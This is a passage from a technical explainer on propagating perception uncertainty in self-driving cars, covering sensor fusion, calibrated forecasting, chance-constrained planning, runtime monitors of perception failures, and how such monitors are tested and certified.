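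A fixed R makes this mistake more likely. *Deep LG-Track* (2025) notes that many trackers use a fixed R, although uncertainty varies from measurement to measurement even with the same detector. *CANMOT* (2026) shows with nuScenes data that the noise also differs between object classes.

A detector's confidence score cannot replace R because it doesn't give the variance of an object's position. *UTrack* (2024) estimates this variance from the spread of the many overlapping boxes that a detector predicts for an object before removing duplicates. As with an ensemble, the spread cannot reveal an error that all the boxes share.

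### Keeping several classes open

Instead of passing on one label, a tracker can pass on a probability for each type of object. Suppose it gives an object in the next lane a 40% probability of being a vehicle, 35% of being a bicycle and 25% of being a pedestrian. If the probabilities of entering the car's lane are 2%, 5% and 60% respectively, the overall probability is

0.40 × 2% + 0.35 × 5% + 0.25 × 60% ≈ 18%.

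With only the most likely label, "vehicle", the planner would work with 2%.

In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) built this idea into a forecasting network called HAICU, which receives each object's class probabilities along with its position and movement. They also found that in 1,118 hours of data from Lyft's test cars, 2.1% of the objects changed their most likely class while under observation. A majority vote over half a second corrected only 1% to 3% of these cases, so the problem was usually not momentary.

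Lyft's classifier nevertheless nearly always gave almost all of the probability to one class, so passing on its probabilities adds little beyond the label. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues therefore released a dataset from Tokyo with less confident probabilities. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) used this dataset to compare HAICU with Trajectron++, a similar network that does not use class probabilities. For three-second forecasts, the average error of the best of five sampled paths was 0.63 metres for HAICU and 0.72 metres for Trajectron++.

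In Herzberg's case, class probabilities would have helped only if the classifier had given "pedestrian" a noticeable probability. The NTSB has not published those scores. The system could have kept its record of her earlier positions whatever the scores were.

### Combining sensors

Uber's software gave priority to certain sensors and to more recent detections. A common alternative is to weight each measurement by the inverse of its variance:

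x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If a radar measures an obstacle at 20 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and a camera measures it at 24 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the combined distance is 20.2 metres, because the camera gets little weight. But if the camera's standard deviation is wrongly given as 0.5 metres too, the combined distance is 22 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.35 metres. This estimate is 2 metres away from both measurements, yet its standard deviation is smaller than either sensor's, because the formula for the combined variance σ² ignores the difference between the measurements.

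Software can check for such a conflict by dividing the difference between the measurements by √(σ₁² + σ₂²). The result is 1.9 in the first case, which is plausible, and 5.7 in the second. A value that high almost certainly means a stated variance is too small or the sensors have measured different objects. The average of the two measurements is then a poor basis for planning. The car could allow for both positions, or brake for the nearer one, until later measurements resolve the conflict.

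The weighting also assumes the errors are independent. Suppose a tracker averages ten measurements of a position, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.32 metres. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the same badly aligned camera took all the images, the standard deviation of the average is 0.91 metres. A tracker that assumes independence would still calculate 0.32 metres, because it treats each repeat of the shared error as new evidence.

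The same thing happens when two components send estimates that both contain the same radar data. Covariance intersection is safe for any correlation between the estimates, but its stated uncertainty is larger. When two estimates of one distance are equally uncertain, the combined estimate has the same stated uncertainty as either one alone. *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm* (2025) addresses measurements from several sources that arrive late or in the wrong order. The algorithm first matches detections that belong to the same object, then combines them in a Kalman filter.

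### From position to forecast

A planner needs to know where other road users will be in a few seconds, so forecasting software has to include the tracker's uncertainty in its predictions. In *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that a forecasting network trained in the usual way learns to be overconfident, regardless of the variance it receives as an extra input. The training method rewards the network for putting as much probability as possible on the position where the road user ended up, which favours narrow forecasts.

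The team added a second term to the training loss that penalises forecasts for differing from a distribution centred on the true position, with the tracker's variance. They tested the result on vehicles in nuScenes, using a real lidar detector and tracker. The table shows how many true positions lay inside the regions the networks forecast three seconds ahead.

| Network | Region meant to hold 39% | Region meant to hold 86% | Region meant to hold 99% | Average error |
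|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 4% | 15% | 21% | 3.66 m |
| With the tracker's uncertainty | 36% | 55% | 67% | 3.09 m |

Passing on the uncertainty made the forecasts more accurate and much less overconfident. But a planner that relied on the 99% region would still have been wrong in a third of cases.

### A monitor for forecast errors

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, present a monitor that checks whether forecasts have become worse than they were on familiar data. It compares each forecast with what the other road user then did, and groups the errors into blocks of m = 50. For block k, it measures the distance D_k between pairs of successive errors and the pairs typical of familiar data. It then updates a running score:

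W_k = max(0, W_{k−1} + D_k − ζ)

The offset ζ is set at 0.05, the usual distance for familiar blocks, so normal variation tends to cancel out while a lasting deterioration builds up. The monitor raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b.

Guo and Su use pairs of successive errors because, even in familiar traffic, errors switch between a low mode in simple situations and a high mode in complicated ones. The pairs also show how often the mode changes, so the monitor can tolerate ordinary switching and still react if the pattern changes.

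The guarantee has two parts:

worst-case average delay ≤ m × b / (√d − √a)² + m × √d / (√d − √a)

mean time to a false alarm ≥ m × exp(q × b)

Here d is the distance between the new and the familiar error patterns minus ζ, a is a noise term that shrinks with longer blocks, and q is a positive constant. Raising the threshold increases the delay proportionally but the guaranteed time between false alarms exponentially, which suits a carmaker that needs very few false alarms.

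The proof assumes that the errors follow the two-mode model before and after the change, and that the familiar pattern is known exactly. In the experiments, that pattern came from the forecasting network's training data, on which errors are often smaller than on new data, so a deployed monitor might raise more false alarms. The change must also be large enough, because the bound on the delay makes sense only if d is larger than a. By Guo and Su's formula, a is at least 0.20 for blocks of 50, so the error patterns must differ by more than 0.25. The paper does not give the distances in its tests.

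Guo and Su created changed driving data artificially by shifting recorded positions by up to a metre, which made the forecast errors about two and a half times as large. The monitor separated changed from familiar driving with an AUROC of 0.93 on American highways, 0.89 on nuScenes and 0.84 in dense traffic in Beijing. At thresholds that caught 95% of the changed cases, it also flagged 24%, 31% and 39% of the familiar ones, respectively. At the same rate of false alarms, it detected changes with 15% to 35% less delay than the best competing monitor.

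In one comparison, the delay was 17.5 time steps, which is hard to reconcile with blocks of 50 steps unless the tests used overlapping blocks. The paper gives the mean time to a false alarm in that comparison as about 2 but gives no unit, so a carmaker cannot convert it into false alarms per hour.

The monitor also cannot score a forecast until it has observed the true movement. With a three-second forecast, the first complete error is available after three seconds, and the score requires many errors. The method suits lasting changes such as snow or unfamiliar driving habits, but it would be too slow for a single pedestrian whom the car has tracked for less than six seconds.

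### A safety margin from a chance constraint

A chance constraint limits the probability of a collision during a planned movement. Suppose the limit is 1% for hitting a pedestrian, and the error in the pedestrian's estimated position, measured in the direction of the car, is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The car must then stay at least 2.33σ from the estimated position.

With σ = 0.5 metres, the margin is 1.16 metres. If the true standard deviation is 1 metre, the probability of contact is

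1 − Φ(1.16 / 1) ≈ 12%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A stricter limit does not make up for the wrong variance. With a limit of 0.1%, the margin grows to 1.55 metres, but the true probability is still about 6%.

Many planners apply the limit on collision probability separately to each time step, so with a 1% limit per step, the total probability over ten steps could be as high as 10%. The limit also covers only objects on the planner's list, so it provides no margin around a pedestrian the detector missed.

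Large variances are also a problem, because they widen the gap a car needs. With σ = 0.5 metres, a car 1.9 metres wide needs a gap of 4.2 metres to pass between two pedestrians. With σ = 1 metre, it needs 6.6 metres, and on many streets it would have to stop. Since the uncertainty of a forecast grows with time, a planner that plans far ahead may find no permitted path, even though each pedestrian would probably have stayed on the pavement.

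Shah and colleagues measured this trade-off in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. Their planner uses a chance constraint and accepts forecasts from either HAICU or Trajectron++. When they cut HAICU's variances to a quarter, the car covered 70% of the distance a human driver had covered, up from 60%, but the average time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. Multiplying the variances by five did not make the car safer, since the average time to collision also fell, to 2.0 seconds. However, these averages have standard errors of about 0.7 to 0.8 seconds.

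### Tests in which the car's actions have consequences

Many studies evaluate planners in an open loop, comparing the planned path with a recording and then returning the car to its recorded position. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) plans with several sampled forecasts and has an open-loop collision rate of 0.96%, compared with 3.71% for an earlier method. *UncAD* (2025) passes on uncertainty about the road map and reduces conflicts with the edge of the drivable area by 27% on nuScenes. Neither figure measures how a cautious or careless decision changes the next situation. Measuring that requires a closed loop, in which the simulated car carries out its plans.

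In Shah and colleagues' closed-loop tests with eight-second forecasts, the planner scored 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++ on a measure that combines safety, progress and comfort. With three-second forecasts, the scores were closer, at 0.72 and 0.64. Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to HAICU's better-calibrated forecasts.

The results support this explanation only in part. The nuPlan data contain no class probabilities, so HAICU could not use the information it was designed for. Both networks had the same calibration error over eight seconds, and HAICU's was slightly worse over three. HAICU did better on another measure, the probability it gave to what happened. But a simple rule that every road user keeps its current velocity did far worse than both networks on that measure over eight seconds, and the planner still scored 0.72 with it, well above its score with Trajectron++.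 The paper also reports time to collision instead of the number of collisions, so it does not show that passing uncertainty along prevents collisions.

### End-to-end driving networks

The steps described so far belong to a modular system, in which engineers can specify what the tracker sends to the forecaster. An end-to-end network instead learns to turn sensor data directly into a planned path. It doesn't have to reduce an object to a single label partway through, so it can carry uncertainty forward in its internal values. But engineers can't easily check whether it does. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues note that such implicit uncertainty is hard to analyse or to test with "what if" questions.

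*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a monitor, RiskMonitor-G, to UniAD, an end-to-end network that still produces intermediate tracks and forecasts. The monitor was trained to predict whether a planned path would bring the car too close to another road user. When the predicted risk was high, the car braked to a standstill. The table gives the share of closed-loop runs that ended in a collision. The simple rule brakes when the planned path overlaps UniAD's own forecasts.

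| Other road user | UniAD alone | With the simple rule | With RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Approaching head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 55.6% |
| Coming from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% |

This is good evidence that a monitor's alarm can prevent collisions in a closed loop. Much of the gain came from comparing UniAD's path with its own forecasts, which the network had produced but not used well. General measures of uncertainty helped little. Monte Carlo dropout had an AUROC of 0.50 in these scenarios, no better than guessing.

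However, every scenario in that test was dangerous, so it could not measure needless stops. Xiong and colleagues examined false alarms on nuScenes recordings with four end-to-end networks. At one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G warned of only 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, which included plans that passed within a metre of another road user. It warned of 71% to 84% when the rate rose to one false alarm every 30 seconds. In 11% to 21% of the dangerous plans, the network had not detected the other road user. With UniAD, the monitor caught few of these plans at a false positive rate of 10%.

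*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) presents a method that corrects an end-to-end network's path before the car follows it. On 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97, and from 8.2 to 5.6 per kilometre. The correction includes a term that rewards progress. Without it, the car had even fewer collisions but moved forward much less, so a collision count alone would favour a car that hardly drives. The method does not pass on perception uncertainty, so its result, like RiskMonitor's, does not show how much passing it on would contribute by itself.

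### When the fallback is dangerous

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the car's response is safer than continuing to drive. Arizona's rules for driverless cars give a complete stop as an example of a "reasonably safe state". Stopping may be safe in a car park, but a car that stops in a live motorway lane becomes an obstacle for traffic approaching at 100 km/h or more.

Hard braking can cause a rear-end collision even before the car has stopped. A driver who follows one second behind at 100 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs 14 metres more than the gap provides. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unexpected braking.

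When hazards are rare, even a small risk from the fallback can outweigh its benefit. In the earlier example of a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate, about one alarm in 5,000 was real. If one in 1,000 emergency stops on a motorway led to a crash, this monitor would cause about five crashes for every one it could prevent.

Handing control to a human is also risky. Uber relied on the operator as its main safeguard in emergencies, but the operator had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they become less attentive the more rarely it fails. Improving the perception system can therefore make the operator a less reliable fallback.

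A car can avoid some of these problems by matching its response to the probability and urgency of the danger. Xiong and colleagues suggest calibrating the predicted risk and braking less when it is lower. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h because an object's class is unclear shortens the braking distance by 36% and gives the sensors more time, with little risk to following traffic. The planner can also keep several fallbacks within reach, as AESOP does, so that the car does not have to stop in its lane when a hard shoulder is available. In a case like Uber's, where the object had been moving towards the car's lane for several seconds, the car could begin such a response before the object was identified.

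## Testing and verifying the monitor itself

A car can respond to a danger early only if its monitor warns dependably, and ISO/PAS 8800 leaves developers to argue how dependable the monitor is. An assessor would want to know how often the monitor misses a perception failure, how often it raises a false alarm, whether it tends to fail together with the perception network, and what happens when it breaks.

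### How many failures a test needs

Suppose developers want to show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of the network's failures. They collect n independent failures, and the monitor catches all of them. If the true miss rate were 1%, this would happen with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. Once that probability falls to 5%, the developers can claim a lower miss rate with 95% confidence:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or 299 failures.

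If the monitor misses one failure, the test needs 473 failures in total, and if it misses two, the test needs 628. The table gives the numbers for other targets, assuming the monitor misses no failures and the network fails once in 1,000 hours.

| Miss rate to rule out | Failures needed | Hours of driving |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (low coverage for hardware) | 6 | 6,000 |
| 10% (medium coverage) | 29 | 29,000 |
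| 1% (high coverage) | 299 | 299,000 |
| 0.05% (the target derived from BMW's example) | 5,990 | 5,990,000 |

A hundred test cars, each driving eight hours a day, would take just over a year to cover 299,000 hours. If the network improves to one failure in 10,000 hours, the same test takes ten times as long. False alarms are much easier to measure because ordinary driving is plentiful. About 300 hours without a false alarm are enough to show that the rate is below one in 100 hours.

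The failures have to be independent. If 300 missed detections come from only 30 drives, each with one lasting cause such as a dirty lens, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which support a bound of 9.5%. Developers also have to find the failures without relying on the monitor, because if they only look where it raised an alarm, they will never find a failure it missed. For this they need labelled recordings or a second set of sensors better than the car's own.

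### Injected failures and unknown anomalies

Developers can obtain failures much faster by causing them. They can blank out part of the camera image, add glare in a simulator or place strange objects on a simulated road. They then know the correct answer and can repeat the test at will. But they have also decided how often each kind of failure occurs. The miss rate on the road is

miss rate = Σ_k w_k × m_k,

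where m_k is the monitor's miss rate for failures of kind k, and w_k is the share of real failures that are of this kind. Injection can measure m_k, at least to the extent that the simulated glare resembles real glare. It cannot measure w_k.

It also gives no value of m_k for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Suppose that the known kinds make up 95% of real failures and the monitor misses 1% of those failures. The same test results are then consistent with an overall miss rate anywhere from 0.95%, if the monitor catches every failure of an unknown kind, to 5.95%, if it catches none.

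Developers can estimate a monitor's performance on unknown kinds of anomaly by holding some kinds back during tuning. For example, they can tune the monitor without any images of animals and then test it on animals. This is a fairer test than one with familiar anomalies, but the sample size is the number of kinds held out, not the number of images. If a monitor catches all of 20 held-out kinds, developers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would catch more than 86% of kinds, and only if the 20 are a random sample of the kinds vehicles will encounter. SMIRK's tests had the same problem because they used only four shapes. Hodge and colleagues warn more generally that the measured performance of OOD detectors depends heavily on which OOD samples the testers choose.

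### FAME: written rules for the network's output

One way around this problem is to check what the network reports instead of how unusual its input is. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME) as a verifiable safety mechanism for this purpose. It works in five steps:

1. Engineers turn safety goals into precise rules in signal temporal logic, a language for stating how measured values must behave over time.
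2. They try to break the rules in simulation with sensor faults, bad weather and unusual data, and adjust the limits to reduce false alarms.
3. A program translates the rules into monitoring code.
4. In the car, the code follows the data going into and out of the network and checks the rules on every new frame. A violation triggers a response such as a controlled stop, a switch to a backup or slower driving.
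5. The car records each violation so that engineers can improve the network or the rules.

A simple rule looks like this:

G((distance < 30 ∧ pedestrian) → F[0, 0.1](confidence > 0.8))

G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point within 0.1 seconds", so whenever the network reports a pedestrian less than 30 metres away, its confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds.

For their experiment, Yang and Wang used a stricter rule, which requires the network's confidence to be above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead of the car. The code stores the most recent results and counts how many are above 0.8. With a window of 20 frames, for instance, it would allow two frames at or below 0.8 and raise an alarm at the third.

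The rule was tested in the CARLA simulator with the object detector YOLOv4, in 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. YOLOv4 failed to meet the requirement in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures (93.5%). It raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios.

With only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. On the hardware scale, that range spans low to high coverage. Yang and Wang calculate a similar interval for false alarms, from 0 to 3.6% of ordinary scenarios. If a scenario lasts one minute, the upper limit would mean about two false alarms an hour. They give no false alarm figure for the 69 difficult scenarios in which YOLOv4 met the requirement, although false alarms are most likely there.

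The 29 detections also vary in importance. In one, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian on the pavement, and YOLOv4's confidence dropped to 0.6 for three frames, but the network never lost the pedestrian completely. In another, the low sun blinded the camera and YOLOv4 missed a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor detected the miss because YOLOv4 had detected the pedestrian earlier.

The rule's main weakness is that it applies only to people whom the network has already recognised, so it cannot catch a pedestrian whom the network never detects. In the two cases that the monitor missed, YOLOv4 had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that forbids the network to label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has data on which objects are pedestrians, but a car on the road would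 need another source for that information.

"Verifiable" here therefore means only that engineers can check whether the code applies the rule correctly. Yang and Wang did this by comparing the code's results with a separate evaluation of the recordings. Such a check cannot show that the rule catches the network's dangerous errors, and Yang and Wang acknowledge that FAME is only as good as its specifications.

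They also suggest that a monitor developed to ASIL B could support a network with an ASIL D task. ISO 26262 allows such a split, for example into B and B, but the network would still have to meet ASIL B. Each part would also have to satisfy the safety requirement by itself, as with BMW's redundant channels. A rule that only checks the network's reports could not do this, because it cannot find a pedestrian itself.

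### A hardware check adapted to a classifier

*Trust Your Generator* (2024) borrows more directly from hardware monitoring. It uses a scheme from ISO 26262 in which one function calculates a result, an inverse function calculates the input from that result, and a plausibility check compares the recovered input with the original. For example, if a program turns a pedal position of 40% into a torque of 80 newton metres, the inverse should turn 80 newton metres back into 40%.

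An image classifier has no exact inverse, because it discards most of the image on the way to its answer. The paper therefore trains a network to approximate one:

1. The classifier processes an image x and outputs a class and a set of internal features.
2. A generator, which is a network that creates images, draws a new image x̂ from the class and the features.
3. A third network, the monitor, receives x, x̂ and the features and decides whether to accept the classifier's answer.

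If the classifier mistakes a deer for a car, the generator should produce an image with the features of a car, and the monitor can detect the difference between that image and the input. The aim is to flag every input outside the model's scope, meaning every input the classifier gets wrong. The perfect-detector experiment supports this definition.

The team tested the method on CIFAR-10 and used no driving images. On test sets not used in training, including handwritten digits, fabric textures and adversarial attacks, the monitor had a balanced accuracy of 99.5%. This is the average of two shares: the wrong answers it correctly flagged and the right answers it correctly accepted. The classifier's ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-10 images were the hardest to detect, and ordinary mistakes may well be the most common kind for a car.

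The test also leaves out altered pictures that the classifier still classified correctly, so the result does not show how often the monitor would reject such pictures unnecessarily. To create changed conditions, the team blurred, rotated or brightened pictures until the classifier failed.

The hardware idea contributed little. Removing the original image from the monitor's inputs lowered its accuracy by about 25%, while the generated image and the features together added only about 4%. Most of the monitor's performance evidently came from running a second network on the same image as the first.

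### EvoEye: searching for a monitor's blind spots

Rules and generators both depend on developers knowing where a monitor is weak. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) automates the search for weak points. Its monitor is a small network that uses the driving software's own messages to predict whether the car will collide in the next three seconds, rather than to detect unusual inputs. The network receives the detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands over five successive time steps, at 20 steps per second.

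The search for blind spots repeats four steps:

1. After each simulated drive, the program calculates the monitor's average error, which is the difference between the predicted risk and what happened.
2. It picks an earlier drive at random. If the monitor's errors in similar drives were large or varied widely, the program is more likely to create a new drive close to this one. Otherwise it tends to choose one from the whole range of possibilities.
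3. It simulates the new drive and adds the result to the training data.
4. After every 20 drives, it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors.

Cheng and colleagues tested EvoEye with Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in two simulated situations. In one, six other vehicles overtake, cut in or brake on a highway. In the other, the car crosses an intersection with five vehicles. The researchers used separate data to set the alarm threshold for a false positive rate of 5%. The table gives recall and precision for dangerous frames.

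| Monitor | Highway: recall / precision | Intersection: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 11.1% / 5.7% | 35.0% / 51.3% |
| EvoEye before the search | 48.9% / 21.7% | 64.8% / 71.1% |
| After six hours of random drives | 42.6% / 23.2% | 69.5% / 69.3% |
| After six hours of searching | 56.4% / 24.8% | 75.0% / 68.5% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 37.8 percentage points in recall, from 11.1% to 48.9%, comes from the monitor's design, before any search. The search added 7.5 points on the highway and 10.2 at the intersection. It did better than random drives, which lowered recall on the highway. But after the search, the monitor still missed 69% of the dangerous highway frames it had missed before, and 52% of those at the intersection.

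Calculated from the published highway figures, the false positive rate was about 7% both before and after the search, rather than staying at 5%. At 20 frames a second, that is nearly 5,000 flagged frames an hour.

Cheng and colleagues also report that, before the search, the monitor warned of all 25 highway collisions and 98 of the 99 at the intersection. Its precision implies that it raised an alarm in about 67 of the 75 highway drives, including about 42 of the 50 without a collision. A monitor that raised an alarm in every drive would also have warned of every collision. Requiring three flagged frames in a row reduced the number of collision-free drives with an alarm only to about 39.

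The median warning time was 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds at the intersection, which would be long enough for a car to brake. However, the study counts a frame as dangerous only in the last three seconds before a collision. By that definition, more than half of the highway warnings began as false alarms, and some of them may have had nothing to do with the collision that followed.

A search like this is a good way to improve a monitor, but its results don't give a miss rate, because the program deliberately collects drives on which the monitor does badly. Cheng and colleagues correctly measure recall on randomly chosen drives that they had set aside earlier. However, all the drives vary the same 20 settings on the highway and 10 at the intersection, such as the speeds and starting positions of other vehicles, so the search cannot find a blind spot for deer unless one of those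 settings puts a deer on the road.

### When the network and its monitor fail together

Even a well-tested monitor is of little use if it fails whenever the network does. Engineers can multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both fail only if the failures are independent. In that case, a network that misses 1% of pedestrians and a monitor that fails in 5% of encounters would both fail in 0.05% of encounters, or one in 2,000.

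Suppose both use the same camera and one encounter in ten takes place against a low sun. The table shows invented rates with the same averages.

| Light | Share of encounters | Network misses | Monitor is blind | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Low sun | 10% | 9.1% | 41% | 3.7% |
| All | 100% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 0.37% |

Both now fail in one of about 270 encounters, more than seven times as often as the multiplication suggests. The correct formula is

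P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(monitor fails | network fails).

The network fails in 1% of encounters, and both the network and the monitor fail in 0.37%, so the monitor misses 37% of the network's failures. It catches only 63% of them, although it works in 95% of all encounters. This example assumes that the two fail independently under any given lighting. A monitor that uses the network's internal features could do worse, since the network may already have discarded information that both need.

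Engineers cannot rule out the worst case, in which the monitor misses every network failure, from the two averages alone. They have to measure the conditional rate on real network failures, which again requires the 299 failures and the 300,000 hours. Using a different sensor for the monitor makes a low conditional rate more plausible, but engineers still have to measure it because conditions such as fog can affect both camera and lidar.

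The three proposals differ in how much they share with the network. *Trust Your Generator* uses the classifier's input image and features. FAME can read raw sensor data as well as the network's outputs, but the rule in the experiment used only the outputs, so the monitor had separate code but still depended on the network for its information. EvoEye also relies on the driving software's list of objects, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the monitor has to infer the danger from other signals.

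### Certified bounds on a detector's score

Mathematical proofs would be valuable where tests are too small, and researchers have proved some properties of OOD detectors. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) describes a classifier whose confidence is guaranteed to stay low on an unfamiliar image even if somebody changes every pixel slightly.

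They use interval bound propagation, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose that two pixels have the values 0.50 and 0.30, each may change by up to 0.01, and a unit in the network calculates 2x₁ − x₂. Its normal output is 0.70. The highest possible output is 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73, and the lowest is 2 × 0.49 − 0.31 = 0.67. The next layer receives this range as its input, and so on. In general, with weights W, offsets b and an increasing activation function σ, the upper limit for a layer is

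upper = σ(max(W, 0) × previous upper + min(W, 0) × previous lower + b).

The ranges of the logits give an upper limit on the softmax confidence, and training lowers this limit on a large collection of unfamiliar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that a network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes gives every class less than 22.7% confidence for a photograph of a chimpanzee, as long as no pixel value changes by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Complete uncertainty would be 10% for each class.

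Some training outliers look much like familiar images, and a network forced to stay uncertain about all of them would become uncertain about ordinary images as well. The version used for the chimpanzee therefore enforces the strict limit only on the 80% of training outliers for which it is easiest to meet.

Later methods are easier to combine with existing networks. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) joins a certified detector to an ordinary classifier with almost no loss of accuracy. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) certifies detection for any network architecture without additional training. Its guarantee holds within a limit on the total change to the image instead of a limit on the change to each pixel.

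Each of these certificates covers only small changes to one image. A change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in a normal photograph and is hardly visible. Moving the chimpanzee's arm or adding fog changes many pixels far more. The certificate for one photograph of a chimpanzee does not cover another photograph, let alone an animal nobody has tested. At the larger change that researchers usually test, 8 of 255 steps, *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) finds that certified detectors cannot match the performance of detectors trained on attacks, although the latter have no guarantee.

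Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, report that even leading detectors are highly vulnerable to small deliberate changes to the image. Their method adds random noise to several copies of the image, takes the median score and checks how much the scores vary, since they vary more for unfamiliar images. In experiments, this improved AUROC under attack by up to 40 points over earlier methods, though that does not prove the method is robust. With 25 noisy copies, as in one of the paper's examples, the car would have to run the network 25 times per image.

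A proof can also address the wrong quantity. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines a detector that keeps learning during operation and has a certified limit on false alarms. In a stress test, the researchers moved the outliers step by step towards the nearest normal data.

| Distance moved towards normal data | False alarms | Outliers detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
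| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The certificate remained valid throughout, even though the detector became almost useless. An assessor would have to check that a guarantee covers missed failures before crediting it.

### When out-of-distribution detection is learnable

A more ambitious proof would show that a detector trained only on familiar data will recognise any unfamiliar input. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend a 2022 conference paper on when this is possible. They consider a set of possible worlds, each with one distribution of familiar inputs and one of unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if a single training method, using only familiar data, approaches the lowest achievable error in all of these worlds as the amount of data grows.

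If the set includes every possible world, detection is not learnable. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap. Suppose 2% of familiar images and 10% of unfamiliar ones look exactly alike, perhaps as dark shapes at dusk. The detector must either accept these images and miss 10% of the unfamiliar ones, or reject them and raise false alarms on 2% of the familiar ones. Which is better depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur, and the training data do not show that.

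Even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap, a detector can still fail to tell them apart. The same training images, none of which shows a person in an orange cape, could come from a world where such people are a rare part of the familiar data or from one where they are unfamiliar. A detector trained on these images must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. More data would settle this case, but any finite amount leaves others undecided.

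Fang and colleagues also prove positive results under extra assumptions. Without overlap, detection is learnable by fully connected networks exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. *Trust Your Generator* lists a finite input space among its requirements for this reason. Every digital camera meets this condition, but the number of possible two-megapixel colour images has about 15 million digits. The theorem guarantees success given enough data, which may be far more than anyone could collect.

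If familiar data can follow only finitely many distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single detector does nearly as well as possible on both the familiar data and every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. To check this condition, developers would need to know which unfamiliar inputs might occur. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and recommend different methods for different situations.

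Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They call detection uniformly learnable if developers can state in advance how many examples are enough for every world in the set. It is non-uniformly learnable if the method eventually succeeds but developers cannot know beforehand how many examples it will need. The paper confirms that detection can be impossible in both senses even without overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes possible if unfamiliar inputs always lie at least a distance τ from familiar ones, because the detector can then accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. If the familiar data also fit into a region of limited size, developers can state the number of examples in advance.

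That number can be enormous. If each image has 64 features and τ is about a tenth of the width of the region, the region has roughly 10⁶⁴ cells, and in the worst case the detector needs examples from most of them. Real images probably occupy only a small part of the region, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have convenient properties of this kind. For a safety case, the harder problem is that developers cannot measure how far unknown objects are from the training data. SMIRK's road worker shows that a person can be on the wrong side of the threshold.

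### Faults in the monitor

A monitor can also break. If its software hangs and the car treats the absence of an alarm as normal operation, nobody will notice the fault until the network fails as well. This is a latent fault, like the relay stuck closed in the power steering example.

Frequent tests shorten the time such a fault can stay hidden. If a monitor breaks once in 10,000 hours and is tested every T hours, it is out of order for about T / (2 × 10,000) of the time. Testing it every 400 hours, roughly a year of driving, leaves it out of order 2% of the time. Testing it at the start of every half-hour trip reduces this to 0.0025%.

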